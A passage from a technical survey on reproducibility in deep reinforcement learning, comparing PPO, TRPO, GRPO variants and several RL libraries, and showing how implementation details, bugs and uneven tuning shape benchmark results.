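| PPO's lead over TRPO | 501 | 470 | 220 |
| Share of the algorithm | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Share of the details | 408 | 397 | 288 |

The code details account for more than 80% of PPO's lead over TRPO on Walker2d and Hopper, and for more than all of it on Humanoid. The algorithm still matters, though neither one is consistently better. When both programs have the details, their intervals do not overlap on Walker2d, where PPO is better, or on Humanoid, where TRPO is better. Engstrom and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that the core algorithm does not seem to have a significant impact.

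PPO used the code details from OpenAI Baselines unchanged, whereas the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO. Some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid may come from this extra tuning. The researchers also thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first version of PPO and TRPO.

### Why clipping cannot hold the policy in place

Clipping should keep the new policy close to the old one, but it acts only after the policy has moved. For a single sample, the gradient of PPO's objective is

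$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\hat A_t>0\text{ and }\rho_t>1+\epsilon,\ \text{ or }\hat A_t<0\text{ and }\rho_t<1-\epsilon,\\ \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each update starts from the old policy, so every ratio $\rho_t$ is initially exactly 1 and no sample is clipped. The first gradient step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping. Its length depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, not on $\epsilon$.

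In an invented example, a policy with one parameter $\theta$ picks action 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta=0$, where the probability is 0.5, and the agent has sampled action 1 with an advantage of +1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the ratio rises to 1.10 after one step, just under 1.20 after two and 1.29 after three. Clipping stops the updates only after the third step, when the ratio is already past the limit of 1.2. With a learning rate of 4, the first step takes the ratio to 1.76. Clipping then sets the gradient to zero, which leaves the ratio at 1.76 instead of bringing it back to the limit. In a real network, all states share the same parameters, so steps made for other samples can move the ratio even further past the limit.

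Engstrom and colleagues measured probability ratios and KL divergence during training on Humanoid. The largest ratios consistently exceeded PPO's limit, both with and without the code details. The average KL divergence still stayed moderate, comparable to TRPO's cap of 0.07. It rose during training without the details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. A learning rate that shrinks to zero would produce such a fall, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

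Huang and colleagues found a more drastic effect on Atari, where the KL divergence exploded at the first policy update if they did not divide the pixel values by 255. They also recommend debugging by checking the ratios in the first minibatch, where no clipping should occur. If any ratio differs from 1, the program has failed to reconstruct the probabilities used to choose the actions.

If the learning rate accounts for much of PPO's performance, a program without clipping should also perform well once properly tuned. Engstrom and colleagues tested this, searching over the code details as well as the learning rate. The unclipped program averaged 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO without the details on all three tasks, though the intervals overlap slightly on Walker2d. It fell clearly short of full PPO only on Walker2d.

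The tuned settings help explain why the PPO paper's ablation gave such a different result. Without clipping, the best learning rates were five to seven and a half times smaller than those for full PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d they were 0.00006 and 0.0000725. Schulman and colleagues had run their unclipped version at 0.0003, the same rate as the clipped one. Their result shows that clipping allows larger steps, but it is a weak test of whether PPO can work without clipping.

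### More choices, more agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, put more than 50 such choices into a single program and trained over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. When they varied everything at random, the agents hardly learned, and varying one choice at a time would have missed interactions between choices. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups and drew random combinations within one group, keeping the rest close to the standard PPO settings. They ran each combination with three seeds and took the median score. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group.

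| Detail | Finding |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Lowers scores at every threshold tested |
| Small starting weights in the policy's last layer | Raise the score on Humanoid by 66% |
| Learning-rate annealing | Helps on four of five tasks, but only slightly except on Ant (15%) |
| Observation normalization | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Observation clipping | Little evidence of a benefit |
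| Tanh activation | Best of the activation functions tested |
| Gradient clipping | Small benefit |

The results mostly agree with the 16-configuration experiment but differ on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had seen a benefit from reward scaling. Normalizing the value function, which has a similar purpose, clearly hurt there, though it was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the conflict may arise because they had switched value clipping off. This is plausible because value clipping makes the units of the reward matter much more.

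They found more support for PPO's objective. When they compared it with several other objectives within the same program, it did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient did worse on every task, probably because it is unsuited to several passes over the same batch. TRPO was not among the alternatives, so this result does not contradict the four-program comparison. Limiting how much the policy changes seems to be important, while the choice between PPO's and TRPO's methods of doing so matters less.

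Huang and colleagues instead wanted to reproduce the official PPO code exactly, without judging which parts of it help. Their 37 details consist of 13 general ones, nine for Atari, nine for robot tasks, five for networks with memory and one for actions with several discrete parts. Some look arbitrary, such as pressing the fire button at the start of certain Atari games. Apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where that piece of code came from. Another detail, arguably a mistake, is that the code treats an episode that runs out of time as if the robot had fallen. Huang and colleagues kept it to match the official code. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that correcting it made no difference on tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps.

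The official PPO code changed over time. On the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored 275 in the original paper, 114 with a version of the code from October 2018, and 409 with the final version from January 2020. A researcher who compared a new method with "the official PPO" could therefore have used a weak or a strong baseline, depending on when they downloaded the code. Other libraries' versions of PPO differ too.

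### Are the details part of the algorithm?

One can reasonably reply that an algorithm is whatever its program does. Normalizing inputs or choosing sensible starting weights is good engineering, and users of PPO get the higher scores whatever the cause. Huang and colleagues define PPO by its final official code. They also argue that the clipped objective is still a good choice, because it performs about as well as TRPO's and takes less computation.

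This defends PPO as a complete package, but not the claim that clipping made it better than TRPO. Most of the details work equally well with either algorithm. Adding them to TRPO would have raised its score by 259 to 444 points per task without changing its central idea. PPO written from the paper's formulas, without the details, would have scored 2,735 on Walker2d, slightly below plain TRPO. When only one of the algorithms being compared has these details, readers can tell which package is better but not which idea to build on.

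A fair comparison of PPO and TRPO gives both algorithms every implementation detail they can share. When one algorithm can't use a detail directly, it needs an equivalent. For example, TRPO has no policy learning rate to anneal, so Engstrom and colleagues let its KL cap change during training instead.

### GRPO and its variants in one program

The same problem has returned in the training of language models. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective but needs no value network. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the advantage of answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ is

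$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Researchers have published many variants. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes them as GRPO with one or two of five components swapped. Dr. GRPO, for instance, does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, gives every token equal weight and replaces questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

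Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested such components one by one in a shared program. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems. Some runs started from base models and others from versions already trained further, and many effects depended on this starting point. Weighting all tokens equally helped the 8-billion-parameter base model, but weighting all answers equally was usually better for the further-trained one. A higher clipping limit helped the further-trained models but had little effect on the base models or harmed them.

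Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation can let questions that the model has almost mastered dominate the update. If seven of eight answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the division turns the wrong answer's advantage from −0.88 into −2.65. If four are correct, a wrong answer gets only −1. Liu and colleagues took the standard deviation over the whole batch instead, weighted all tokens equally and kept the plain PPO objective. On base models, this simple combination beat both GRPO and DAPO. However, the published configuration lists a single seed, and all the models came from one family.

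Smaller studies also find that the best method depends on the setting. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) compares GRPO with a simpler version that learns only from better-than-average answers. GRPO averaged 65.7 against the simpler version's 65.3 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but 51.4 against 41.4 on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), PPO did better on questions that need a single fact and GRPO on those that combine several. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) puts 51 methods into one framework and finds that their ranking can reverse with model size.

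The largest comparison used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its success rate $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$:

$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and a larger $B$ means a steeper rise. The fit separates methods that learn faster from methods that reach a higher ceiling. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about ±0.02 for $A$.

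Numerical precision had one of the biggest effects. Language-model training usually generates answers with one program and computes gradients with another, and rounding makes their token probabilities differ slightly. The ratios $\rho_t$ are then wrong from the start, a fault that Huang and colleagues' debugging test is designed to catch. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. By contrast, three ways of normalizing the advantages, including those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, performed about the same.

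The choice of objective affected the ceiling much more in early comparisons than in the final recipe. In the early comparisons, GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for a whole answer, and CISPO, which caps the ratio without discarding any token's gradient, both reached much higher ceilings than DAPO's objective. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe and undid them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Going back to DAPO's objective left the ceiling about the same and lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77. Removing the 32-bit fix also made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped a larger one. They kept both choices, arguing that a detail that seems redundant in one setup can prevent instability in another.

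## Same algorithm, different library: implementations that do not perform alike

Most researchers who need PPO or TRPO for a comparison download a library of ready-made code and run its version instead of writing their own. Henderson and colleagues tested how much the choice of library matters by training the same TRPO policy network in three codebases: the original TRPO code, the research library rllab, and OpenAI Baselines.

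### Three versions of TRPO

The network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Each program trained it for two million steps with five seeds. The table compares the average final returns with those of PPO from OpenAI Baselines, which scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper.

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper | PPO's lead on HalfCheetah | PPO's lead on Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,939 | 2,674 | 262 | 116 |
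| rllab | 834 | 1,303 | 1,367 | 1,487 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 | 1,996 | −38 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO beats TRPO by 14% or scores more than ten times as high, depending on which TRPO implementation it is compared with. The smaller lead is less than its standard error of about 350 points, so it may be due to chance. A new method that averaged 1,000 points would beat two of the three TRPO implementations and lose badly to the third.

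Of the three TRPO implementations, the one in OpenAI Baselines did worst on HalfCheetah but best on Hopper, so a researcher who tested it only on Hopper would have found nothing wrong. The ranking also depends on the network's activation function. When Henderson and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, another common choice, average HalfCheetah scores were 3,041 for the original code, 784 for rllab and 1,045 for OpenAI Baselines. PPO with ReLU scored 2,971, slightly less than the original TRPO code.

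Some differences between the programs were known. The rllab version offered only a linear value function, while the others used a neural network. In the supplement's direct comparison, rllab and the original code also collected 20,000 steps per batch, compared with a default of 5,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of hidden code differences from those of the known ones, but it does resemble what happens when an author uses a library without modifying it. Henderson and colleagues recommended checking that any new implementation of an older method matches the original code's results.

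### Bugs in popular reimplementations

OpenAI (2017) described the problem in May of that year, when it released the first part of OpenAI Baselines. Of the ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms it looked at, six had subtle bugs that a community member found and the programs' authors confirmed. These ranged from mild bugs, such as ignoring the gradient on some examples, to serious ones, such as reporting scores higher than the true result. Such bugs are easy to miss because the program still runs and the agent may still learn something.

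One bug came from an ambiguous sentence in the DQN paper, which says that its authors clipped the "error term" to between −1 and 1. DQN trains a network to reduce the error $\delta$ between its prediction of $Q$ and a target. With the usual loss, $\delta^2/2$, the size of the correction is proportional to $\delta$. A programmer can read the sentence in two ways:

$$\text{clip inside the loss: }\ \tfrac12\operatorname{clip}(\delta,-1,1)^2,\qquad\text{clip the correction: }\ \operatorname{clip}(\delta,-1,1)\,\nabla Q.$$

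Suppose a DQN network predicts 2 and the target is 10. If a programmer takes DQN's error clipping to mean limiting the error to 1 before computing the loss, the loss is ½ and stays at ½ when the prediction changes slightly. The gradient is then zero, so the network learns nothing from a large mistake. The correct reading is to clip the error term in the gradient, which makes the network apply the same correction as for an error of 1. OpenAI cited a public DQN program that performed poorly because it clipped the error before computing the loss.

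OpenAI also found a bug in its own code. Its agent played the game Seaquest badly because the code that converted the screen to grayscale gave green the wrong weight, which made the fish disappear. The developers noticed only when they looked at the processed images.

They advised fixing bugs before tuning, because tuning a faulty program can produce settings that compensate for the fault. Such settings may work badly in a correct program, which is one reason good settings may not transfer between libraries.

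OpenAI wanted its library to keep new methods from looking better only because they were compared with "buggy or untuned versions of existing algorithms". The low TRPO score on HalfCheetah shows that a downloaded reference implementation can still be a weak baseline.

### Papers that swap implementations

In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues looked for papers that treat different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent. They searched the 5,449 papers accepted by the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2023, selecting those with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries. They identified 16 such papers at these conferences and seven elsewhere, dated 2017 to 2024.

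Some of the 23 papers used an implementation other than the original, and others used different implementations of the same algorithm in different experiments. Raghunath and colleagues, for example, ran SAC with one agent and with several agents, but used a different implementation for each. The results differed only slightly, so Hundal and colleagues argued that changing the implementation could easily reverse the outcome.

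The count of 23 does not measure how common the practice is, because the filter missed papers that cited only one library. Using another implementation is also harmless if it performs like the original.

### Differential testing for programs that behave randomly

To compare implementations, Hundal and colleagues adapted differential testing, a standard method in software engineering. A tester gives two programs the same input and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program may contain a bug. The tester does not need to know the correct output, which is useful here because nobody can calculate in advance what score a correct PPO program should reach on a game.

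The method in its usual form fails for reinforcement learning because even the same program gives different results from run to run. Hundal and colleagues therefore treated the settings as the input and the scores from repeated runs as the output. They compared the sets of scores using the bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and probability of improvement that Agarwal and colleagues had recommended. They counted one program as better than another only if the whole interval for its probability of improvement was above 0.5 and the upper end was above 0.75. For individual games, they used analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than expected from the scatter between runs.

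In a pilot study, they trained five DQN implementations on three Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. Most did worse than the version in Google's library Dopamine, which DQN's authors had recommended as an accurate alternative to their own code. Hundal and colleagues found two differences between Dopamine and a popular library called Stable Baselines3:

- DQN receives several recent frames at once. When some are missing, Stable Baselines3 fills the gap with copies of a frame, while Dopamine uses zeros.
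- DQN explores by taking some actions at random, and the share of random actions falls during training. In Stable Baselines3 it starts to fall immediately, but Dopamine waits until much later.

The second difference might explain why the learning curves rose at different speeds, since OpenAI had found that this schedule had a huge impact on its own DQN. However, the pilot did not isolate the schedule's effect.

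### Five PPO libraries on 56 Atari games

The main experiment compared the PPO implementations in OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, Tianshou and RLlib. Hundal and colleagues ran each library five times on each of 56 Atari games, a total of 1,400 runs. They used settings close to those of the original PPO and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 training episodes. The whole study took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

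Half of the runs in OpenAI Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL achieved superhuman scores, compared with fewer than 15% in RLlib and Tianshou. By the researchers' criterion, each of the first three libraries outperformed both of the others, while the first three did not differ significantly from one another over the full set of games. With 280 runs per library, the gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

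For example, if a new method achieved superhuman scores in 30% of its runs, a paper could report twice the success rate of PPO in RLlib, even though the method would clearly lose to PPO in CleanRL.

According to the ICLR Blog Track, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL built their PPO to match the final OpenAI Baselines code closely, so the agreement among these three better libraries is not independent evidence that each is correct. If the original code contains a mistake, the other two may contain it too.

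### Nine games on which the better libraries differed

The three better libraries differed significantly on nine of the 56 games, though the overall comparison did not show these differences. The table gives their average scores and those of OpenAI Baselines after its episode length was corrected.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | OpenAI Baselines | OpenAI Baselines, corrected | Significant after the correction? |
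|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | No |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | No |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | No |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | Yes |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | Yes |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | Yes |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | Yes |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | Yes |
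| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | Yes |

Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL cap episodes at 108,000 frames because that is the default in Gymnasium. OpenAI Baselines uses the older Gym, whose default allowed longer episodes. On Atlantis, the longer limit made PPO in OpenAI Baselines score more than twice as high as PPO in CleanRL. On Double Dunk and Tennis, scores were much lower with the longer limit. The bug report by rajdeepsh, *Atari environments do not default to 108K frames (27K steps) per episode*, includes a one-line fix.

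With the longer limit, the agent plays for more time before the game restarts, so it trains on different data. It also has more time to gain or lose points, so its score can change even if it plays no better or worse. The experiment did not separate these two effects.

Hundal and colleagues also found that the libraries differ in how they clip gradients and in whether they average them across several processes. They turned off gradient clipping in all three libraries and, in a separate test, gradient averaging in OpenAI Baselines. The score differences remained in both tests, so neither detail explained them.

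With a 5% threshold and 56 tests, chance alone would produce about three significant results even if the programs were identical. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0009. Four of the original nine differences meet this threshold: Atlantis, Double Dunk, Krull and Chopper Command. Of the six that remain after episode length is corrected, only Chopper Command meets it, with a p-value of about three in a billion. The other five have p-values between 0.006 and 0.036, so some of them could be false alarms.

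In *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*, a report to CleanRL's developers, hexonfox (2024) argued that random seeds were unlikely to explain the differences because the programs performed similarly on the other 50 games. This is weak evidence against chance in the five less certain games, since chance would also leave most games without a significant difference.

Another user, sdpkjc, replied that Stable Baselines3 corrects the way OpenAI Baselines handles episodes that run out of time, while CleanRL keeps the original behavior. If this correction mattered, Stable Baselines3 should perform differently from the other two, and it does on Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon. But sdpkjc was unsure that the correction has much effect on Atari, and it cannot explain Chopper Command, where OpenAI Baselines is the outlier. According to Hundal and colleagues, the developers of Stable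 Baselines3 and CleanRL suggested this difference and a difference in value clipping as possible causes, but the paper does not report a test of either.

At the time of publication, the maintainers of OpenAI Baselines had not acknowledged the bug report or the proposed fix. The library was last updated in January 2020, so a researcher who downloads it for a comparison has to know about the episode limit and change it.

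Testing on many games was important for finding these differences. Hundal and colleagues noted that the small subsets of Atari games proposed as benchmarks to save compute would have missed six of the nine.

### Why two libraries did so badly

Tianshou's developers traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their own repository. Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, so the result does not show that Tianshou's PPO is weak when configured correctly. But other researchers who relied on the example could have ended up with the same weak baseline. The developers said they already planned similar comparisons with other libraries.

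The cause of RLlib's low scores remained unknown. Its developers had not responded to the report about PPO, although they had confirmed an inconsistency in their version of SAC. Hundal and colleagues acknowledged that they might have configured RLlib's PPO incorrectly.

*Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, a post on the forum of Ray (the project that includes RLlib), lists the same settings as the report to CleanRL and gives the full program. On Alien, the RLlib agent scored about 300, while agents from the three better-performing libraries scored more than 1,000. On Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the RLlib agent scored about −20 and the others about 20.

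The program sets an option called `vf_clip_param` to 0.1, the value that the list of settings gives for value clipping, one of the nine PPO details. In OpenAI's code, value clipping limits how far a prediction can usefully move in one round. But a reply in another thread, *Ray RLLIB PPO does not solve very simple problem*, explains that RLlib's option caps the loss itself. With $c$ for the cap, $V$ for the prediction and $V_{\text{targ}}$ for the target, the loss is

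$$\min\big[(V-V_{\text{targ}})^2,\ c\big].$$

Once the squared error exceeds $c$, the loss is constant and has no gradient. The wrong reading of the DQN paper causes the same problem. With $c=0.1$, the value network learns only from states where its prediction is already within about 0.32 of the target. If it predicts 0 and the target is 1, it learns nothing from that state. Under OpenAI's rule, the prediction could still move by about 0.1 per round.

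This would leave the agent with a poor value function and therefore poor advantage estimates. It is a plausible explanation for RLlib's scores, but confirming it would require rerunning the experiment with a larger cap.

RLlib's default cap is 10, which allows learning from errors of up to about 3.2. Ray's documentation tells users to raise the cap if they expect large values. The older part of the code also prints a warning when the average reward exceeds the cap, but it checks the reward per step, whereas a value adds up rewards over many steps. Most steps in an Atari game bring no reward, so the value errors could be far above the cap without triggering the warning.

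Other users had similar trouble. In *PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, the average reward on Alien was above 1,000 in Stable Baselines3 and below 100 in RLlib. In an earlier thread, *Issues reproducing stable-baselines3 PPO performance with rllib*, a user matched the network and settings for a navigation task but could not reproduce Stable Baselines3's performance. Someone later suspected a bug in the value function, and the thread ends with a report that a code change had solved the problem.

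Copying settings between libraries can therefore fail because the same number controls different things in each one. Using each library's defaults doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The next table compares the settings from the Atari test with the defaults in RLlib's current code.

| Setting | Atari test | RLlib default |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00025, falling during training | 0.00005 |
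| Steps per batch | 1,024 | 4,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 30 |
| Limit on the probability ratio, $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $\lambda$ in GAE | 0.95 | 1 |
| Penalty on KL divergence | None | Initial weight of 0.2 |

Hundal and colleagues used the same settings for every library and did not tune each one separately. Their experiment shows that researchers cannot safely switch libraries and keep their old settings, but it does not measure how well each library's PPO could perform after tuning. Some of the gap might disappear with better settings for RLlib.

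### Repeating a study of DDPG with another library

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the library could change a study's conclusions. They chose *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), which recommends settings for TRPO and DDPG and has more than 300 citations. Its DDPG experiments used the code released with Q-Prop rather than the original DDPG program. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on HalfCheetah with DDPG from Stable Baselines3, using the same settings and five runs for each option.

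| Setting | Finding with the Q-Prop code | Finding with Stable Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of hidden layers | (400, 300) is best | (400, 300) and (100, 100) are about equal, and both beat (100, 50, 25) |
| Factor that multiplies rewards | 1 is best | No clear difference |
| Samples per training batch | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Two of the three conclusions no longer held. In both cases, the recommended option was no worse than the others but lost its advantage, so a researcher who followed the advice while using Stable Baselines3 might not have seen the promised gain.

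The replication does not prove that the library alone caused the change. Five runs can miss a real difference, and DDPG is especially erratic. Islam and colleagues split ten DDPG runs with identical settings into two groups of five and found that the average curves differed. The network sizes may also differ, since the original text lists (64, 64) and the replication used (100, 100).

Henderson and colleagues' results provide another check, because they tried three network shapes for DDPG's policy in three codebases. The table gives average returns on HalfCheetah from five runs each.

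| Hidden layers | OpenAI Baselines | Q-Prop code | rllab |
|---|---|---|---|
| (64, 64) | 4,198 | 2,771 | 1,573 |
| (100, 50, 25) | 5,600 | 1,638 | 1,224 |
| (400, 300) | 5,579 | 2,845 | 850 |

Each codebase had a different best-performing network shape, though some margins are tiny and the standard errors are as large as 624. The choice of codebase mattered more than the choice of network. Even the worst result in OpenAI Baselines was higher than the best result in either of the other two codebases.

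Using the Q-Prop code, Henderson and colleagues found that the (400, 300) network led the (64, 64) network by only 74 points, although Islam and colleagues had found it clearly better with the same code. Henderson and colleagues used a larger batch and did not scale down the rewards, so the best network may depend on these settings as well as on the library. Researchers who take recommended settings from an earlier paper therefore need to test them again in the code they will use for the comparison.

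## Simple and retuned older methods that matched newer ones

Good settings depend on the task and the length of training as well as the library. Authors usually tune a new method for the experiment at hand, but they may leave the older method with settings chosen for a different experiment. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups gave simple or older methods more careful treatment, and many of these methods matched newer ones.

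### Why the older method gets less tuning

Authors can publish a new method as an improvement only if it beats older ones. If it loses, they look for bugs and try other settings, but they have little reason to do the same for an older method that loses as they expected. This uneven effort adds to the "designer's curse" that Patterson and colleagues described.

In an invented example, a new method and an older one are equally good. Across all reasonable settings, each method's true average score follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. The researchers try 50 settings for the new method and five for the older one. On average, the best setting they find scores about 1,450 for the new method and 1,233 for the older one. Tuning the older method more would shrink this gap of 217 points, but running more seeds would not, because both settings really do perform that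 well.

### Linear policies on simulated robots

By 2017, researchers routinely used multi-layer neural networks to control the MuJoCo robots. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) tested whether the tasks required such networks. Their simplest policy computes each joint torque as a weighted sum of the robot's positions and velocities, plus a constant and random noise. A second policy first passes the positions and velocities through sine functions with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the last, linear layer. They trained both policies with the natural policy gradient, a close relative of TRPO, and averaged the results over three seeds.

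The table compares final scores. The two simple policies were scored without the random noise, and the network scores are TRPO results from the OpenAI Gym website.

| Task | Linear policy | Random sine features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
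| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy beat the network only on Swimmer, but came within 1% of it on Hopper and Humanoid. The sine features beat the network on five of the six tasks, but on only three when the noise was left in.

The trained robots were also fragile. Each episode starts the robot in nearly the same position, so a policy can learn one repeating movement and little else. A small push made the walker fall, and it could not get up. Rajeswaran and colleagues then changed the task so that the walker sometimes started on the ground. The linear policy learned to stand up and move forward but walked less efficiently than the network. A policy with 500 sine features did best.

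They concluded that the standard tasks cannot show which kind of policy is best. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects that linear models are unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics. That may well be true of harder tasks, but it does not make the standard tasks better evidence for deep networks.

### Random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and dropped the policy gradient. Their method changes the policy's weights at random and moves toward changes that earn more reward. It uses no value function, and the policy itself adds no noise to its actions. The full version, augmented random search, works as follows:

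1. Start with a matrix of weights $M$ in which every entry is zero. The action is $M$ times the normalized state.
2. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ of the same size as $M$.
3. For each $\delta_k$, run one episode with the weights $M+\nu\delta_k$ and one with $M-\nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Call the total rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
4. Rank the random matrices by the better of their two rewards and keep the top $b$.
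5. Update the weights, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\sigma_R$ for the standard deviation of the $2b$ rewards that remain:

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(r_k^+-r_k^-\big)\,\delta_k.$$

6. Update the mean and variance used to normalize the states, and return to step 2.

If adding $\delta_k$ earned 300 points and subtracting it earned 200, the update moves $M$ in the direction of $\delta_k$. The basic idea is at least 50 years old, but the additions matter. Without normalization, Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for Humanoid. Without the division by $\sigma_R$, the steps on Humanoid would have been about a thousand times larger after 300 updates than at the start.

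The next table shows the highest average reward each method reached within a fixed number of steps. Mania and colleagues estimated the deep methods' scores from published graphs.

| Task | Steps | Random search | PPO | SAC | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 110 | – | 120 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 | – | 2,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 | – | 0 |
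| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 | – | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | – | 3,000 | 1,250 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | – | 3,500 | 800 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | – | 11,500 | 1,800 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | – | 2,500 | 0 |

Random search beat PPO on three of four tasks and SAC on two of four, though SAC scored more than twice as high as random search on HalfCheetah. TRPO's best score on Hopper is lower after two million steps than after one million. The two figures come from different papers, since the best score within a single run cannot fall as training continues.

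This comparison favored the simple method in two ways. Mania and colleagues chose its settings separately for each task, using the same three seeds whose results they reported. They also removed Humanoid's bonus for staying upright from the training reward, then restored it for the final scores. The bonus is 5 points per step, so a robot can score almost 5,000 by standing still, and random search tended to converge on that behavior. The bonus also casts doubt on older comparisons. Q-Prop's threshold for Humanoid was 2,500, about half the score for standing still.

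Mania and colleagues then ran the chosen settings on 100 new seeds. About 70% of the runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. At that rate, three new seeds would all succeed less than 1% of the time, yet the average over the three tuning seeds had passed the Walker2d threshold. Some failed runs learned too slowly, and others got stuck in poor ways of moving. Successful Humanoid runs also produced different gaits, with some robots hopping on one leg or walking backward.

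They could do so many runs because the method takes little computing time. On one machine with 48 processors, half of the Humanoid runs reached 6,000 points within 21 minutes, and three quarters did so within 45. TRPO takes about a day. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) attributes the strong results to the number of dimensions each method has to search. Randomly changing the actions adds dimensions at every step of an episode, while the number of policy weights stays fixed. In the paper's example, exploring through actions means searching 6,000 dimensions, and exploring through weights means searching only 17.

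Mania and colleagues used their own results to show how tuning exaggerates efficiency. The ranking in step 4 adds one more setting, $b$, and tuning it cut the episodes needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000. Like most papers, theirs did not count the episodes spent searching for settings. They also describe an extreme case, in which a program with a fixed random seed looks for the lowest point of a curve. By trying about 1,000 step sizes, a researcher can find one that lands within 0.001 of the lowest point in a single step. The program then seems to need one sample, but the search used about a thousand, and a new problem would require a new search.

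These results refute the belief that random search needs far more data on these tasks. They also show that high MuJoCo scores are not evidence that a robot needs a deep network. They do not show that deep networks or policy gradients are ineffective.

### Rainbow and SimPLe on Atari

Atari 100k, the benchmark with only two hours of play per game, became popular through a method called SimPLe. In *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the next screen and reward, then used its predictions in place of the game. SimPLe plays 6,400 real steps, improves the predictor, trains a PPO agent on at least 800,000 predicted steps, and repeats. This uses 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million predicted ones in total. Researchers call such methods model-based, and call methods without a predictor, such as PPO and Rainbow,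 model-free.

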